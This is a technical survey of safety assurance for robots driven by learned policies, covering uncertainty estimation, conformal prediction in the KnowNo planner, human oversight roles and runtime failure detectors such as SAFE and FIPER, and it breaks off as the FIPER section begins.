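# Safety assurance for robots with learned controllers: uncertainty, human oversight and regulation

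## Learned controllers, uncertainty and what safety assurance must show

A robot's controller turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as programs, but many robots now use a learned controller, called a policy, which is a function trained from data. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers have long-established ways of producing it for programs, but several of these work less well for a policy, because nobody wrote out its behaviour or can determine it by reading the code. Makers also have legal duties, in Europe under machinery and AI law, but the engineering question of what could justify trusting such a machine comes first.

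### Programmed and learned controllers

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, an announcement of new models from Google DeepMind, Parada (2026) describes most robots as pre-programmed or steered by a person to perform narrow, repetitive sequences. The program for an arm that moves parcels from a belt to a shelf might contain a list of positions, a speed limit, and a rule that cuts the motors when a force sensor reads above some value. An inspector can find that rule, ask whether the value is right, and trace the paths through the program that lead to it. A learned policy for the same job consists mostly of millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusted together. The policy may make the arm back off when it meets resistance, but interpreting the weights is still a research problem, so the inspector has to watch the arm to find out.

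Policies are trained mainly by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot themselves, and training adjusts the policy until its output matches what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions, a reward function chosen by the designer scores the results, and training increases the total reward over a run. Ahmed and Begum (2026) argue in *TAIL-Safe* that total reward is poorly suited to safety, because a single violation makes a run unsafe no matter how much reward the rest of it earned.

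A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them, step by step, into a short sequence of movements. *AWM-VLA* (2026) credits Diffusion Policy, a 2023 system, with establishing this technique for robots that act on camera images. Flow matching is a similar technique with a simpler training objective. The random start is useful because people demonstrate most tasks in several ways, and it lets the policy follow one of them instead of averaging them. If some demonstrations pass a kettle on the left and others on the right, the average path would hit the kettle.

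A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot motions. Early VLAs produced movements as tokens, the units of text that language models output, while newer ones attach a diffusion or flow generator to the part that handles images and text (*Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, 2026). *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studies SmolVLA, which takes in two camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint state. In ten refining steps, it turns noise into a chunk of 50 successive actions, each of seven numbers. Some robots add a planner above the VLA. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu), one model in Google's current design handles conversation and plans the steps,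 then passes the motor work to a VLA.

### Why a good test record proves less

Testing has never covered every case for hand-written programs, and it doesn't for learned policies. But when a reviewer can see that a program runs the same ten lines of code in a tested and an untested case, they have a reason to apply the test result to both. A learned policy gives them no such reason and presents three difficulties.

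There is no written specification to test against, because nobody can write out in full what "tidy the kitchen" requires. That is much of the reason for learning from data. The demonstrations stand in for the specification, but they leave open which features of a scene the policy ends up relying on. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found policies relying on the wrong features, which ordinary test scores had not revealed. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household handling tasks. When they blanked out the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that succeeds in 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO runs, did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks, though clearly worse on the longest tasks. When they swapped the goal in the instruction, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero, and the policies tended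 to carry on with the original object.

Errors also compound. An imitation policy is trained on the situations its demonstrators encountered. A small error moves the robot slightly away from those situations, to where there is less training data and the next error will probably be larger. Ahmed and Begum report that imitation policies often fail for this reason even in conditions their training covered. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unrecoverable error at each of 500 steps, it finishes about 61% of its runs, even if drift does not make later errors more likely.

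Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a policy is trained and those in which it is used. Fei and colleagues varied seven factors in LIBERO, including lighting, background, camera viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. Changing the viewpoint and starting pose reduced performance the most. Later work has repeated the test with newer models. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced its own model, which also learns to predict how the scene will change.

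| Policy | Ordinary LIBERO | Camera changed | Starting pose changed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | Fei and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 65.67% | 60.77% | *RoboSeed* |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | *ΔWAM* |

The rows come from different training set-ups, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the policies score almost equally in the first column but not in the other two. Within a year, one model has come to perform almost as well from changed starting poses as from the standard ones, but changing the camera still reduces its successes by more than a third. All of these results come from simulation, with changes that the benchmark's designers chose, so they do not show how often changes of that size occur in a real kitchen.

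The number of test runs also matters. *RoboSeed* used 50 runs per task for the ordinary benchmark. If a robot completed 50 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as almost 6%, at 95% confidence, and this bound holds only for conditions like those of the test.

### The safety case

A safety case is the structured document that sets out the argument and its evidence. It begins with a top claim, such as that a robot may unload dishwashers in homes where adults are present. It breaks this into smaller claims (the gripper cannot exceed a certain force, the arm stops when a hand enters its workspace) and supports each with a test, a calculation or a proof. Much of the argument depends on the conditions attached to these claims. Ahmed and Begum give a small example of conditions that are narrow but can be checked. Their system monitors an imitation policy and steers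 it back when a run looks likely to fail. They claim its assurance only while objects lie within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their expected placement and the lighting leaves them visible.

They also write that the function that scores safety would give a formal guarantee if it were exact. Theirs is learned from data, so they describe the result as empirical assurance. A safety case overstates its evidence if it presents empirical assurance as a formal guarantee, or a statistical guarantee as a proof about every run.

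A safety argument for a learned controller can seldom rest on the policy making no errors. A more promising argument assumes that errors will occur, but that something will detect them in time for a person or a simpler mechanism to prevent harm. It therefore depends largely on whether any part of the robot can detect situations that the policy can't handle.

### Sources of uncertainty

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use an example that serves well here. Someone tells a household robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". There are several bowls on the counter, and one is metal. Four different things can leave the right movement in doubt:

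- The instruction is ambiguous. It fits both the plastic bowl and the metal one, and a perfect view of the kitchen would not change that.
- The world is random. The bowl is wet, and the same grasp holds on one attempt and slips on the next. Camera noise belongs here as well.
- Training has gaps. The developers meant the robot to handle any ordinary bowl, but their demonstrations included hardly any with a lid.
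- Conditions differ from training. The owner has remounted the camera on a higher shelf, so that every image now looks unlike the ones the policy learned from, lids or no lids.

Researchers mostly use a coarser division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more relevant demonstrations. The wet bowl is aleatoric, while the lid and the remounted camera are epistemic. The ambiguous instruction usually counts as aleatoric, which is slightly awkward because asking the owner one question would remove the uncertainty.

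There is a standard formula for the division, which *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies to VLAs. Write $a$ for the action and $\theta$ for the policy's weights, and suppose that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. For a given observation,

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid \theta)] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[a \mid \theta]).$$

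The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose we train five policies on the same demonstrations. The average spread of actions within each policy estimates the first term, and the spread among the five policies' average actions estimates the second. The data determined where to reach for a bowl if all five policies reach for the same place, but not if one reaches for the rim and another for the lid.

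This is why the randomness inside a single diffusion or flow policy is a poor guide to what it has not learned. The policy may produce the same wrong movement every time it is run from fresh noise. Keller and colleagues note that flow-based VLAs do not estimate epistemic uncertainty by themselves, and that training several policies to compare them takes a lot of computation. They instead measure how far a new observation lies, in the policy's internal representation, from the observations in its training demonstrations. In simulation this did about as well as comparing two policies, in as little as about a fiftieth of the computing time. However, the method measures unfamiliarity, and they stress that an unfamiliar situation does not always end in failure.

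Distinguishing the sources of uncertainty is useful in practice because they call for different responses. Asking a question resolves the ambiguity, and more demonstrations fill the gap, but neither helps with the wet bowl, which needs a better gripper or a slower arm. The remounted camera is the most troublesome case because it can also invalidate the uncertainty measurements.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

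Many models attach a confidence to each option they consider. A model is well calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the choices to which a well-calibrated planner gives 80% confidence turn out correct. Neural networks are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that their raw confidences may be arbitrarily overfitted, and Ren and colleagues describe language models that produce wrong plans with full confidence.

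Conformal prediction gets a dependable statement out of an undependable score. It leaves the model as it is and returns a set of answers in place of a single one, built so that the set contains the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Collect $N$ examples that the model did not train on and for which the right answer is known. These form the calibration set.
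2. Score each example by one minus the confidence that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Pick a tolerable error rate $\epsilon$. Take the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil / N$ quantile of the scores: sort them from smallest to largest and read off the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
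4. For a new case, keep every option whose confidence is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

With $N = 99$ and $\epsilon = 0.10$, the position is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.82. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.18. In the kitchen, the planner might give 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.37 to the metal one, 0.09 to a plate and 0.06 to anything else. Both bowls stay in the set, and a robot can ask whenever the set has more than one member. If the owner had said "the plastic bowl", the planner might have given that bowl 0.91 and the other options very little, and the set would have had one member.

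The method works because, if the new case is drawn in the same way as the calibration cases, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with the 99 calibration scores. It therefore lands in the first 90 with probability 90/100 (or a little more, if scores tie), and whenever it does, the set contains the correct option. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model produces sets too large to be useful.

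The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines it informally as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it, and so do some sequences whose members depend on one another. Successive moments of a single rollout (one complete run of a policy on a task) generally do not, because what the robot does now affects what it sees next. The remounted camera also violates the assumption. A designer who calibrated in ten daylit test kitchens has no 90% guarantee for a house where the camera points down from a shelf, and the formula does not detect the change. Extensions cover some kinds of shift, but they need information about how the conditions have changed.

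Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into groups of 90% and 10%. A method that is always right for the larger group and never for the smaller one still has 90% coverage. For a robot, the smaller group might be every task done after dark. No method can guarantee the chosen rate for each case without further assumptions. A designer who knows the groups in advance can calibrate for each separately, given enough examples of each.

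The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, true coverage varies around 90% from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 examples, it typically falls between 88% and 92%.

The number of calibration examples, $N$, also limits how small $\epsilon$ can be, which matters for safety work. The position in step 3 must not exceed $N$, or no score can serve as the threshold and the set has to include everything. An error rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration examples, and one in a million requires 999,999. Conformal prediction suits decisions where an occasional miss is tolerable, so on its own it is a poor fit for keeping a robot arm away from a child.

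### Where people come in

If a robot can detect when it is uncertain, a person may be able to act on that information. "Human oversight" covers several different jobs, and the safety case must show something different for each.

| Role | What the person does | What the safety case must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Watches the robot throughout and decides when to step in | The person still notices in time after hours in which nothing went wrong |
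| Takeover | Controls the robot's motion for a while, then gives it back | The handover leaves enough time, and the person can see enough to use it |
| Answering requests | Replies to a question from the robot, such as which bowl | The robot asks when it should, and the answers are right |
| Remote assistance | Advises from a distance, at the robot's request, while the robot keeps control of its motion | The robot stays safe while it waits, when the link drops and when the advice is wrong |
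| Emergency stop | Halts the motion | The stop works whatever the policy is doing, and standing still is safe |

Takeovers are either human-gated or robot-gated. In a human-gated takeover, the person decides when to take control, so their attention must be reliable. In a robot-gated takeover, the robot decides, so its estimate of its own uncertainty must be reliable. Remote assistance means answering the robot's requests from a distance. It differs from remote driving, where the distant person moves the machine directly.

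Any of these people can make mistakes, but evaluations often don't account for this. Keller and colleagues point out that some studies of deferral, the practice of passing uncertain cases to a second decision maker, assume that the second decision maker is always right. In their own tests, they use a stronger policy in place of the person and measure the actual gain from deferring to it, which can be negative. The guarantee that Ren and colleagues derive also assumes that the human helps accurately.

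The division of work between people and machines is also changing. Parada describes a benchmark that tests whether Google's planning model requests human intervention when it is uncertain, and reports that the model can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Engineers call this kind of stop a safety function, meaning one whose failure could immediately raise the risk of injury. In conventional machines, simple, separately tested hardware performs it. If a learned model triggers the stop, that model needs its own safety case, which involves all the same difficulties as one for a learned control policy.

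## A planner that asks for help: KnowNo

In 2023 Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, turned the microwave example into a working system called KnowNo, for "know when you don't know". Its planner is a large language model. It reads an instruction and a list of the objects in view, then proposes the next step in words, which a separate low-level controller turns into motion. Earlier planners of this kind could already take into account whether a step was feasible. SayCan, for example, combined the language model's score for a step with an estimate of whether the step would succeed in the current scene, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. But they gave the user no way to set how often the robot should get a task right. KnowNo takes that rate as an input and asks for help often enough to reach it.

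### From an instruction to a question

Given the instruction about the bowl and the microwave, KnowNo goes through four stages:

1. The language model sees a few worked examples from other scenes and writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
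2. The model gets the list back as a multiple-choice question and has to answer with one letter. The probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as its confidences.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold set by conformal prediction, which in the earlier calculation meant both bowls.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks which bowl the person means. The person picks the right option, or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the right answer is "not listed", the person supplies the step.

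A language model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, so a wordy description of a good plan can score below a short description of a bad one. The multiple-choice format avoids this because the model scores a single letter for each option. In simulated tasks with vague quantities, where the options varied most in length, a robot that scored whole sentences asked for help every time, while one that scored letters asked in 79% of cases.

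GPT-3.5 was biased towards options labelled D and E over those labelled A and B, regardless of their content. It still reached the target, because conformal prediction doesn't need accurate confidence scores. However, it needed help in 86% of kitchen tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2 model.

The plan fails when the right option is missing from the set. If the set has several options, the person sees that none is right and stops the robot. If it has only one, the robot does the wrong thing without asking, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. The guarantee limits only the combined rate of these two failures, so a safety case would need a separate figure for how often the second occurs.

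Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 examples, and the planner's error rate depends partly on which examples were drawn. To allow for this, they calibrated to a stricter error rate than the one they guaranteed, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. With 400 examples, guaranteeing at most 15% errors requires a calibration target of about 11%.

### Calibrating a whole task at once

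Most household jobs take several steps. If each step's prediction set contains the right option 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all the sets in a ten-step job contain the right option is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. A designer could require 99.5% at each step, which guarantees at least 95% over ten steps even if the errors are related, but the sets would be larger and the robot would ask more questions.

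The more basic problem is that the steps of one task are not exchangeable, because the robot's earlier choices shape the scenes it faces later. A guarantee calibrated on separate steps therefore does not extend to those scenes.

KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration example and gives it a single score, the lowest confidence that the model gave to the correct option at any step:

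$$s = \min_{t}\, \hat{f}(x^t)_{y^t}$$

Here $x^t$ is the planner's input at step $t$, $y^t$ is the correct option and $\hat{f}$ is the model's confidence in that option. If the confidences over three steps were 0.81, 0.34 and 0.66, the task's score $s$ would be 0.34, the lowest of the three. The usual calibration procedure then uses $1-s$ as the measure of error for each task and produces a single threshold for all steps.

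This works because the lowest of several numbers is above a threshold exactly when all of them are. With a threshold of 0.30, the right option is kept at all three steps. At 0.40, it is excluded at the second step, and the whole task counts as a miss. The robot can apply the threshold at each step without knowing what comes later, and the guarantee still covers the complete sequence.

The guarantee covers the whole task even though the calibration tasks only record scenes in which every earlier step was correct. As long as the set contains the right option, the robot either takes it or learns it from the person, so the next scene also follows only correct steps. Once the set omits the right option, the task counts as a failure, and later steps don't affect the guarantee.

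The repair makes the robot ask for help more often. One hard step gives a whole task a low score, low scores pull the threshold down, and a lower threshold lets more options into the set, even at easy steps.

### What the robots achieved

In the first experiments, a simulated arm moved coloured blocks and bowls, with a target of 85% success and 200 runs in each of three settings. KnowNo's success rate stayed closer to the target than that of any alternative. The robot asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction used an odd word for an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), in 69% when it was vague about a position ("next to the green bowl"), and in 79% when it was vague about a number ("a few blocks").

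Three experiments used real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates for a simulated person who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes donuts. The planner knew only some of these preferences. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. In the third, a pair of arms followed only ambiguous instructions. They succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine. For the sorting and kitchen robots, the researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that adds options in order of raw confidence until their total confidence reaches a set level. They tuned that level so that Simple Set produced correct plans as often as KnowNo in simulation.

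| Robot and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | tuned to match | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, all trials |
| Sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | tuned to match | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
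| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | none |

Asking for help roughly doubled the number of completed sorting tasks, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The match with the 75% target is weaker evidence than it looks, because each sorting method had only 50 trials, and 37 successes in 50 are consistent with any true rate from about 60% to 84%. The robot also relied heavily on people, finishing only four of the 50 trials without asking a question.

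KnowNo's guarantee covers only the plan, not its execution. In the kitchen tests, 87% of plans were correct, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because its low-level motions succeeded about 86% of the time. Multiplying the two success rates gives 75%, close to the measured result. To guarantee 85% task completion with that arm, the planner would have to be right about 99% of the time, and it would have to ask for help much more often.

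Most of those motions came from RT-1, a learned policy that works from camera images. KnowNo's guarantee therefore doesn't cover RT-1, whose behaviour nobody can determine by reading its code. For the hardest motions, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, Ren and colleagues assumed that the objects' positions were known and used a scripted movement instead.

### The price of a higher target

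A user who wants fewer failures has to answer more questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) measured this trade-off in *CoFineLLM* at four target success rates, using a small language model to steer an agent around a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes. They also tried to reduce the number of questions by training the model with its later calibration in mind. Their training penalises a wrong action that scores above the threshold, but only when the correct action is already in the set. The model therefore learns to include the correct action before it learns to exclude wrong ones.

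| Target | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Tasks with no question, CoFineLLM | Correct plans, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99.0% |

Between the first row and the last, questions become thirteen times as frequent, and the saving from the special training shrinks from almost three quarters to about 7%. Despite the extra questions, the last column rises by only two percentage points, because the planner far exceeded the lower targets. These results come from one small model in a world with six possible actions, and the exact figures won't carry over to a robot in a kitchen. Questions will probably still become more frequent there as the target gets stricter, since a stricter target always means a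 lower threshold and sets that are at least as large.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot asks questions at sensible moments. A robot can reach its target by asking about everything, or by guessing what most people want. In one of KnowNo's kitchen trials, the robot was told to put "the soda" in "the drawer" when there were two sodas, a Sprite and a Coke, and two drawers. The prediction set contained only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, which Ren and colleagues put down to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The person happened to want that option, so the trial counted as a success without a question. If the person had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

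*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness on a larger scale, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that were harder than KnowNo's. The instructions in each pair are nearly identical, but one leaves something open ("a mug" instead of "a ceramic mug"). KnowNo and two related methods mostly asked for help either always or never, and treated the vague and precise versions alike. Telling the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually gave more accurate results than the conformal methods did. In a text-only test on KnowNo's own kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, KnowNo reached 79% success with help in 80% of tasks, in line with the original results. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that it does well there because those tasks are simple and uniform. Newer planners may well do better, since the models tested were old (the newest were GPT-4 and Llama 3)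 and the calibration sets had 100 examples, compared with KnowNo's 400.

In *Introspective Planning* (2024), the model reasons about the ambiguity before it chooses. The paper reports that KnowNo asked about clear instructions much more often than this method did at the same target. The same problem arises in work on steering learned policies. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which reuses KnowNo's proof for whole sequences, warns that oversized sets make a robot ask too much.

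### The helper and the camera

The proof assumes an accurate helper, and the experiments were designed to provide one. If the helper instead got one answer in twenty wrong, the sorting robot, which asked for help in 58% of its steps, would receive a wrong answer in about 8% of three-step tasks. The guarantee does not account for such errors. The person also has to notice when none of the options is right and stop the robot, which is harder than choosing from a list. When several options are acceptable, the proof requires the person to pick the one that the model ranked highest, so KnowNo shows the options in that order and asks for the first acceptable one. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. Wang and colleagues also assume that the person picks the correct action whenever it is in the set and halts the task otherwise.

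KnowNo also assumes that the detector's list of objects is correct. If the detector reports the metal bowl as a second plastic one, the planner's calibrated confidence applies to the wrong set of objects, and the question it asks ("the left or the right plastic bowl?") may not alert the owner to the mistake. A mild form of this problem occurred in the sorting experiment, where the detector often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers stopped putting them in the same scene. That is reasonable in a test of planning, but a household won't keep these items apart.

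Later work includes perception in the calculation in different ways. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the labelled map that a robot builds as it moves. The robot must reach its destination while keeping a certain distance from each type of object. The guaranteed completion rate accounts for errors in the map without requiring a model of the sensors. However, the method applies to paths through a space and would not help a robot choose between two bowls.

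*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) handles uncertainty about objects more directly. If a vision-language model's output places the bowl in the cabinet, the paper's system, RoVLaP, keeps probabilities for both the bowl being there and not being there, and looks for a plan that allows for either.

### New conditions, and a robot with nobody to ask

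Every KnowNo result comes from tasks drawn by the same procedure as the calibration examples. Ren and colleagues expect a household robot to gather its own examples with its owner, who would have to state what they meant each time. Labelling 400 examples of multi-step tasks took about four hours. The confidence scores are specific to one language model, so replacing the model means calibrating again.

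A threshold can still meet its target after the environment changes. Wang and colleagues reused a threshold from their grid of keys and boxes in a smaller grid of traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Over 80 tasks, 98.1% of the plans were correct, above the target of 95%. The theory doesn't guarantee this result, and the new tasks may have been easier, since the agent also asked for help less often than before.

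*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies KnowNo's lowest-score calibration to a harder task, navigation. A robot has to find an object, such as a bed, in a home it has never seen, and a vision-language model scores each possible move by how promising it looks. For calibration, the researchers searched 500 simulated episodes for successful routes. In each episode, they chose the successful route with the highest minimum move score and used that minimum as the episode's score.

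When no move reaches the threshold, CPNav has nobody to ask, so it goes back to an earlier point and tries a move it had left out. This removes the assumption of a truthful helper, but it only works when a mistake can be undone. A robot can backtrack from a wrong turn in a corridor, but backtracking doesn't help once the metal bowl is in a running microwave.

The proof instead assumes that the moves the robot considers include a route to the object, that the robot executes its moves reliably, and that it has enough steps to try every move the threshold keeps. The last assumption is hard to meet because, in simulation, the threshold removed only moves that scored below 0.06, and the robot had at most 200 steps.

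CPNav found the object in 86.0% of 200 simulated episodes, compared with 81.0% for the same robot without calibration. On a second set of homes, the rates were 77.0% and 68.5%. The guaranteed rate was 70%, which even the uncalibrated robot exceeded on the first set. In two real apartments, the guaranteed rate was 55%, but the threshold was calibrated in simulation, so the guarantee holds only if the apartments resemble the simulated homes in the relevant ways. The robot succeeded in 20 of 24 real trials with calibration and 16 of 24 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

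Chen and colleagues also changed the simulated camera without changing the threshold, which is close to the case of the owner who remounts the camera on a shelf. Lowering the camera from 90 cm to 45 cm cut the success rate from 86.0% to 67.0%, below the guaranteed 70%. Narrowing its field of view from 131 to 69 degrees cut the rate to 40.0%. Part of that loss must come from the robot seeing less, which no threshold could fix. But the calibration gave no indication of the change, and the robot kept applying a threshold chosen to secure 70%.

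## Failure detectors for vision-language-action models: SAFE and FIPER

KnowNo's guarantee does not cover the robot's movements. A robot that correctly plans to put the plastic bowl in the microwave can still miss the bowl when it closes its gripper, then carry out the rest of the task without it. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) recorded simulated failures of this kind, in which VLAs missed an object but still went on to the placing movement.

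A failure detector is a program that runs alongside the policy. At every step it computes a score for how likely the run is to fail, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot can then stop, back up or call a person. SAFE and FIPER, both from 2025, differ mainly in the data they need beforehand. SAFE learns from recorded failures, while FIPER needs only successful runs.

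### From a VLA's features to an alarm

At each step, a VLA's last layer produces a long list of numbers, called features, which the final stage converts into a movement. Gu and colleagues plotted these features for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, on ten household tasks. Features from failing runs gathered in one region of the plot, whatever the task. In one run they entered that region after the robot dropped a pot. (Researchers also use internal features to work out what a policy has learned.)

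SAFE turns this observation into a detector in three steps:

1. The designers run the VLA on several tasks and label each whole run as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong.
2. They train a small network to convert the features into a score. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one.
3. They use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that changes over the course of a run.

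In the simpler of SAFE's two versions, the network has two layers and the score adds up over time:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Here $e_\tau$ is the features at step $\tau$, $g$ is the small network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to between 0 and 1. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps. Either version takes about a minute to train and adds less than a millisecond per step.

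The summed score can only rise, even in a successful run, so a fixed threshold high enough for the last step would miss most early signs of failure. SAFE therefore sets the threshold at each step to $\mu_t + h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at that step and $h_t$ is a margin. The margin is wide enough that a chosen share of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. As in KnowNo, a whole run counts as one calibration example, so the guarantee covers all its steps together.

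### How well SAFE separates failures from successes

Gu and colleagues report their main results as ROC-AUC, which measures how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones across all possible thresholds. The ROC curve plots the share of failures detected against the share of successes that trigger a false alarm at each threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

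The SAFE paper tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO's ten long tasks, with 50 runs per task, and held out three tasks from the detector's training. It also tested a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that closely copies real robot scenes, and π0-FAST on a real arm with 13 tasks. The table gives the results for SAFE's two-layer version, and the last column shows the best other method in each row.

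| Policy and setting | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Best other method, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 74.7 |
| Average of the four | 81.4 | 78.0 | 73.9 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 | 60.3 |

SAFE has the best average, but most of its lead comes from SimplerEnv. The methods that did best on π0 and π0-FAST compare ten sampled actions at every step, which makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST more than twice as slow. Some methods that need only one action, such as measuring how far the features lie from those of earlier successes and failures, also scored slightly higher on these two models than SAFE's two-layer version. SAFE's simulated results varied with the choice of held-out tasks, with a standard deviation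 of 5 to 12 points, so its four-point average lead is fairly small.

On the real arm, a harder test than simulation, SAFE ranked a failed run above a successful one only 64% of the time on new tasks. Gu and colleagues suspect that the failures had less in common because the real tasks were more varied. When plotted, the features of failed and successful runs were visibly separate in simulation but not on the real arm.

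LIBERO stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the ROC-AUC.

The most obvious signal, the probability that the VLA gives to its own output tokens, was a poor predictor of failure. Four ways of combining these probabilities scored between 54 and 62 on new tasks, averaged over the two policies that output tokens. Other researchers try to calibrate the VLA's confidence. According to *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Lee and Har, recent methods for this need labelled successes and failures, as SAFE does. Calibration can make the confidence easier to interpret, but only rescaling it keeps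 the runs in the same order, so the ROC-AUC doesn't change.

SAFE's alarms often came early. On LIBERO with π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the arm had barely moved. The score at that point probably reflects how hard the starting scene is for the policy, since the policy has had no time to make an error. Other failed runs looked fine to a human annotator until time ran out, and Gu and colleagues think detectors struggle with those too.

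### What the threshold guarantees

The conformal threshold limits false alarms. If a designer sets the error rate $\alpha$ to 10%, at least 90% of successful runs should finish without an alarm, provided they are exchangeable with the successful runs used for calibration. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

Limiting missed failures in a similar way would require calibrating on failures that resemble future ones. That is a much stronger assumption, because a robot can fail in many ways that nobody has recorded.

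The limit on false alarms can also easily fail to hold, because SAFE is meant for new tasks but its designers can calibrate it only on familiar ones. Gu and colleagues found that false alarms on new tasks stayed close to the chosen rate on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

### FIPER: two signals and no failures

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, avoid using failure data because producing failures on purpose endangers the robot and its surroundings, and no dataset could cover everything that might go wrong. Their detector, FIPER, learns what successful runs look like and monitors for two kinds of departure from them.

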